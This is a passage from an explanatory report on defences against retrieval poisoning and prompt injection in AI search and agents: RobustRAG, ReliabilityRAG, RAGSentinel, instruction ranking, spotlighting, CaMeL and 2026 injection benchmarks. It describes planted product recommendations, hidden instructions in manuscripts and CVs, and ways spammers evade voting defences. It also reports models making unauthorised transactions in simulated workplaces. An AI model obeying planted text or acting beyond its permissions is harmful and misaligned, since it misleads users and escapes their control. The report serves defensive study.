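times that of the last one. A spammer who can only reach the 50th place has almost no influence, but one who gets a comment into the top result has a great deal.

### Answering from each page separately

An ordinary retrieval system gives the model all the retrieved pages together, so one malicious page can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers.

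Suppose a system retrieves ten pages and gives each one vote. Six support the right answer, two support its rival, and two have no answer. A corrupted page does the most damage if it replaces one that supported the right answer, because the right answer loses a vote and the rival gains one. With one corrupted page, the right answer still wins by 5 to 3. With two, the result can be a 4 to 4 tie. In general, the right answer is safe if

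votes for the right answer − votes for its rival > 2 × corrupted pages

This guarantee holds whatever the corrupted pages contain, so a spammer cannot break it by rewriting them. Xiang and colleagues wanted a mathematical guarantee because attackers have often defeated published defences by adapting to them.

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can express the same thing in different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A page can't gain influence by repeating a word, because each answer counts only once per keyword. The model then writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the pages again. Another version has the model read each page separately and combines the probabilities it assigns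 to each possible next word.

The researchers tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question. Using Mistral-7B, a small model, the keyword version answered 71% of one set of short questions correctly without an attack, while ordinary retrieval answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, the keyword version was guaranteed to answer correctly whatever a spammer put on one planted page. Ordinary retrieval had no such guarantee for any question.

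The guaranteed figure is a worst case. When Xiang and colleagues ran actual attacks on short questions, one planted page produced the attacker's answer 37% to 97% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 3% to 15% of the time with RobustRAG. The defence made the system 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. It can also lose detail in longer answers, because a list of keywords preserves little of the pages' content.

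### Keeping the pages that agree

ReliabilityRAG is designed to keep more of that detail. It also answers from each page separately, but uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions, which means 45 comparisons for ten pages. It looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, gives those pages to the language model together, and discards the rest. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

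The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini when one of ten pages contained a prompt injection. The question figures are the percentage answered correctly, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 from an AI grader.

| | No attack | Top page attacked | Tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| Questions, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
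| Biographies, ordinary retrieval | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Shen and colleagues also prove that their method will very probably exclude every malicious page if there are enough pages and the attacker controls at most a fifth of them. With eight honest pages, the proof holds only if the contradiction checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The checker they used was wrong in about 9% of cases on a standard test. That figure includes other kinds of error, so the checker may still meet the condition, but there is little reason to be confident that it does.

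A harder problem is that a planted recommendation may not contradict honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that a spammer's page must conflict with honest pages, since it promotes a product that would not otherwise appear in the answer. Their argument is convincing for questions with one right answer, but a page that calls SilverPath a good dating app does not contradict a page that recommends a different app. Two honest reviews that each name a different app as the best do contradict each other, so the method could keep the planted recommendation and discard an honest one. The experiments used factual questions and biographies, so they don't show how often this would happen.

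In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also look for outliers, but in how each retrieved page changes a separate model's internal values. They run the question through that model, first alone and then with each page, and record the change. After subtracting the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, they find the centre of the remaining changes and keep the pages closest to it. They expect a false claim to leave a trace in these values even if the page's wording looks normal.

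RAGSentinel remained effective against attackers who knew the method but could not observe the separate model's internal values. But the defender can use a public model for this step, and a spammer who guessed which one could test pages on a copy. The guarantee also requires that planted pages make up less than half of those retrieved and that their internal values in the model differ clearly from those of honest pages. If a museum changes its opening hours and updates only its own page, the correct page may be the outlier.

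### Why voting fails in a data void

All these methods need useful honest pages to outnumber the malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the pages alone.

Germain's hot-dog page shows what happens in that situation. Suppose a system retrieves his page and nine others that say nothing about hot-dog-eating journalists. The nine pages give no answer, and the false claim wins by 1 vote to 0. RobustRAG's keyword version would not prevent this. In the tests on short questions, a keyword had to appear in at least

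min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of pages that yielded an answer. If all ten pages yield one, a keyword must appear in two answers. If only Germain's page does, the threshold is 0.2, and every keyword from that page passes. In fact, a keyword from a single page passes whenever five or fewer pages yield an answer.

Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold in such cases so that the system doesn't discard everything it has found. A company could instead require at least two pages to support an answer. This would stop the system from repeating Germain's claim, but also from answering any question that only one genuine page covers.

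The two-page rule also would not stop a spammer who publishes several pages. The 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14 could fill all ten places. Before counting votes, a system would have to recognise that such pages come from one source, which is difficult when the accounts and wording differ.

The tests mostly use much milder attacks. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method for combining retrieved texts, uses one planted text among eight, a far smaller share than in PoisonedRAG's original attack.

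For some questions, the system could check an answer against an official record instead of other web pages. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that existing defences compare sources with one another and don't consult an authoritative table of the correct values. A table like that can settle what a building code requires or whether a drug has official approval, but there isn't one for matters of opinion, such as where to find the best brunch in Detroit.

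*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains why a retriever can't always keep false pages out of the search results. A voting guarantee covers a single decision, but a retriever selects several texts, so a planted one can be included without ranking first. A retriever is also meant to select texts that closely match the question, and a planted text can do so.

### Ranking instructions and marking outside text

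Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source so that it doesn't obey hidden text in a manuscript. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from web pages, files and tools has no authority of its own. Developers create training conversations in which these sources conflict, and reward the model when it follows the higher-ranking one.

OpenAI also has another AI system attack the model during training to teach it to resist new attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the share of planted instructions the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The model also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI used related attacks to train and test the model, so these results may overstate how well it resists methods that the automated attacker wouldn't generate.

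Ranking works only if the software tells the model where each piece of text came from. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. For example, the software might insert an unusual character between all the words of a web page and tell the model never to take instructions from text marked this way. The technique takes little effort to add to an existing model, but it still depends on the model following that instruction.

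Neither ranking nor marking would reliably stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons, because their prompts arrive as the user's own message. The software would have to record that a prompt came from a link and rank that prompt lower.

### Limiting what outside text can trigger

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a stricter design based on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model. It restricts what can happen as a result. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how two models share the work.

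Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the address in a supplier's latest email and send a contract to it. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts the address and sends the contract. Ordinary software runs the program. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it can't use any tools or give instructions to the planning model. If the email also says to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the inbox isn't forwarded, because the program has no step for that.

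A fraudulent address in the email could still send the contract to the wrong person without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the software sends anything, it checks these labels against a policy, which can block the contract from going to anyone who isn't permitted to read it.

Someone has to write these policies, and a strict one would block the fraudulent address but also a genuine new one that the user wanted the assistant to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, a programming language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance how data will flow. However, a company can add CaMeL to a model it cannot retrain.

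CaMeL does not stop a false recommendation, because a recommendation requires no forbidden action. If a user asks for the best supplement for stiff knees, the program searches the web, has the second model summarise the pages, and shows the summary. A page that praises the worthless capsule can get its claim into the summary without changing any of these steps. The labels would show that the claim came from the web, but they would show the same for every honest claim in the summary. A policy that kept all web content out of the answer would leave nothing to show the user.

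Hidden text in a manuscript or CV could also still work. CaMeL could stop the text from making the software email somebody, but the second model has to read the document to rate it. If the hidden text causes that model to give a higher rating, the program passes on the rating as planned.

### Injection rates in 2026

Companies now publish how often planted instructions succeed against their models. Many use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, based on attacks that people devised in its competitions. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The July figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September figures from OpenAI.

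| Model | July 2026 comparison | September 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

The two comparisons give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their attacks or settings probably differed. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Within each comparison, though, newer models from the same company did better or about the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports.

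The attack success rate also depends on the model's task and the other protections around it. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

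Results against prompt injection in web browsers have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Two months later, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A true success rate of up to about 2% could produce that result by chance. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

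These rates are a poor guide to how well models resist spam. OpenAI's description of the Gray Swan tests lists harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. A model that has learned to refuse those might still follow an instruction on a web page to put a hotel first, because recommending a hotel is harmless in itself. The benchmark also reuses existing attacks, while a spammer can write new ones for a particular model.

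Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for a spammer if enough assistants read the page. Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2%. If the rate were the same for promotional instructions, an instruction on a page that assistants read 10,000 times would work about 20 times. But the spammer could probably do better by making a false claim instead of giving an instruction.

### Sources, warnings and human checks

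If a false claim gets through all these defences, the user is the last person who can catch it. Most AI search systems link to their sources, so a user can discover that a recommendation rests on one Reddit comment. But the user study of references described earlier found that people seldom inspect them. Links also help only if the user can tell, for example, that a company wrote the list that ranks it first.

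A system that answers from each page separately already counts how many pages support each claim. When only one page supports a claim, the system could include a warning in its answer, such as "Only one source mentions this product, and it is a user's comment," instead of hiding the claim. The user would still hear about a good new restaurant, and would know how little evidence there was. A similar warning would have suited Germain's page too.

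The warning would often appear on honest answers, such as a museum's opening hours taken from its own website, so people may stop noticing it. A company could show it only on recommendations and health or financial claims. A spammer could also avoid the warning by publishing several pages, as with voting. We don't know how many people would act on it. The study of references measured whether people inspected links, not whether a warning changed what they believed or bought.

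AI systems don't always give a useful warning, even when they have the information to do so. Chatbots described some of Pravda's claims as "conflicting reports", and a user who reads only that may conclude that both sides have a reasonable case.

Companies can also require a person's approval before an AI agent acts. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. When it told the models which actions needed the user's approval, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't show whether a busy person would read the request before approving it.

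Approval works best when there is a definite action to approve, such as a payment. If an agent offers to buy the knee capsule, the user can ask why it chose that product before approving the purchase. A recommendation alone requires no approval, and the user may buy the capsule later in a shop. Memory controls that let users confirm a new note help in the same way as payment approval, by giving the user a chance to step in before the note can influence anything.

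Human checks can fail even when experts do them, as ICML found when its hidden phrases turned up in reviews. An employer who relies on a recruiter to catch an inflated CV rating faces the same risk. The recruiter is more likely to catch it if they read some of the CVs before seeing the AI's ratings, although this uses some of the time the software was meant to save.
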